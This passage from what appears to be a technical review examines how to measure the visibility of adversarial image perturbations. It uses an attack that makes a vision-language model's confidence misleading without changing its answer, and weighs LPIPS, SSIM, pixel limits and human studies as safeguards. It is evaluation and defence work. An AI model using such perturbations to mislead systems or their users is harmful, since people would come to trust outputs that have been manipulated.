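A score such as an LPIPS of 0.067 means little to most readers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison by scoring two everyday edits alongside their attack. The attack makes a model's confidence misleading without changing its answer to a question about a picture. It uses a plain budget of 8 levels, with no similarity term.

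| Change to the picture | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression (quality 95) | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS score is about 90% of the way from the JPEG's to the crop's, but its SSIM score is only 28% of the way. SSIM compares windows at fixed positions, so it penalises the crop heavily for moving every edge slightly, though few people would notice the crop without the original beside it. A filter that required an SSIM of at least 0.8 would pass the average attacked picture and reject the average cropped one.

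The JPEG comparison shows that the attack does much more damage than a near-lossless save, with 11 times the LPIPS. The crop shows how large a score a harmless change can have. Neither edit resembles the fine grain that an attack adds, so camera noise at several strengths would be a better reference for that. Averages also hide the worst single pictures, where the attack's LPIPS was as high as 0.385 and its SSIM as low as 0.666. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that the change is visible in a minority of pictures on close inspection, and they don't claim that it is invisible.

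This kind of comparison fails when the attack has optimised the measure. In the two-pixel example, a harmless edit of (1, 1) has a measured visibility of 1.01 and a true visibility of 2. The optimised noise has a slightly lower measured visibility, 0.99, but its true visibility is 49 times as high as the edit's.

### Safeguards for optimised and scaled noise

The easiest safeguard is to score an attack on measures that it did not optimise. Hameed and György required a minimum SSIM, which is a fair test for PGD but a weak one for their own attack, because their attack optimises SSIM. An improvement on a measure outside the objective is much better evidence that the change is harder to see.

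Extra measures help less if they miss the same changes. SSIM and MS-SSIM both average over local windows, while LPIPS and FID both depend on network features. It makes sense to use one measure from each family and add a colour measure. Requiring a picture to pass all of them lets fewer visible changes through, but it also rejects more harmless ones. For example, Sharif and colleagues show a slightly rotated horse that looks like the original but has an SSIM of 0.36.

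A limit on pixel changes caps how visible the noise can become when the similarity measure misses it. In the two-pixel example, a limit of 6 changes the optimised noise from (0.1, 9.9) to (4, 6). The true visibility falls from 98 to 52, close to the 50 of even noise. However, the limit also rules out large changes that people would overlook, such as strong noise in a hedge. Xu and colleagues' attack changed some pixel values by up to 56 levels at its near-perfect setting.

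The limit also has to be tight to guarantee much, since the median viewer in Sen and colleagues' study noticed a change of only 6 levels to the central square of the panda. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a more extreme failure, in which some changes to handwritten digits within a pixel limit made people read a different digit while the model's answer stayed the same. On those digits, models trained to resist adversarial noise agreed with people less often.

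Tests with people are the most direct check, as they were for the heart traces and speech recordings. The question people are asked should match the threat. If the attacker only needs the content to survive, as in the pirated boxing match, people can be asked to label what they see. If an inspector would not have the original, it is better to show pictures one at a time and ask whether each looks altered. Showing pairs side by side, or using adjustable noise as Sen and colleagues did, is a stricter test of whether people can detect the change at all. Each study should report the viewing time, the chance level, and the attack's success rate on the pictures that people saw.

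*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements instead of a distance formula to guide an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes altered pictures in rounds. This avoids any mismatch between a formula and what people see, but people must judge the pictures in every round, so the method would be hard to run for the hundreds of steps that gradient attacks take.

Scaled noise needs some of these safeguards less than others. It was not optimised for any similarity measure, so its score on one good measure is more trustworthy than that of noise optimised for that measure. FGSM and PGD noise already has a pixel limit, but scaled noise from an attack without one, such as Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, would still need a limit. The comparison with harmless edits works best for scaled noise, because its score can be read in roughly the same way as a score for ordinary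 damage.

Tests with people matter for both kinds of noise, because similarity scores misjudged what viewers noticed in Sen and colleagues' study even when the scores had not been optimised. Scaling the noise afterwards also protects less against misleading scores when an attacker tries many attacks or masks and keeps the one with the best score. This selection is a weak form of optimisation, and the risk grows with the number of candidates.
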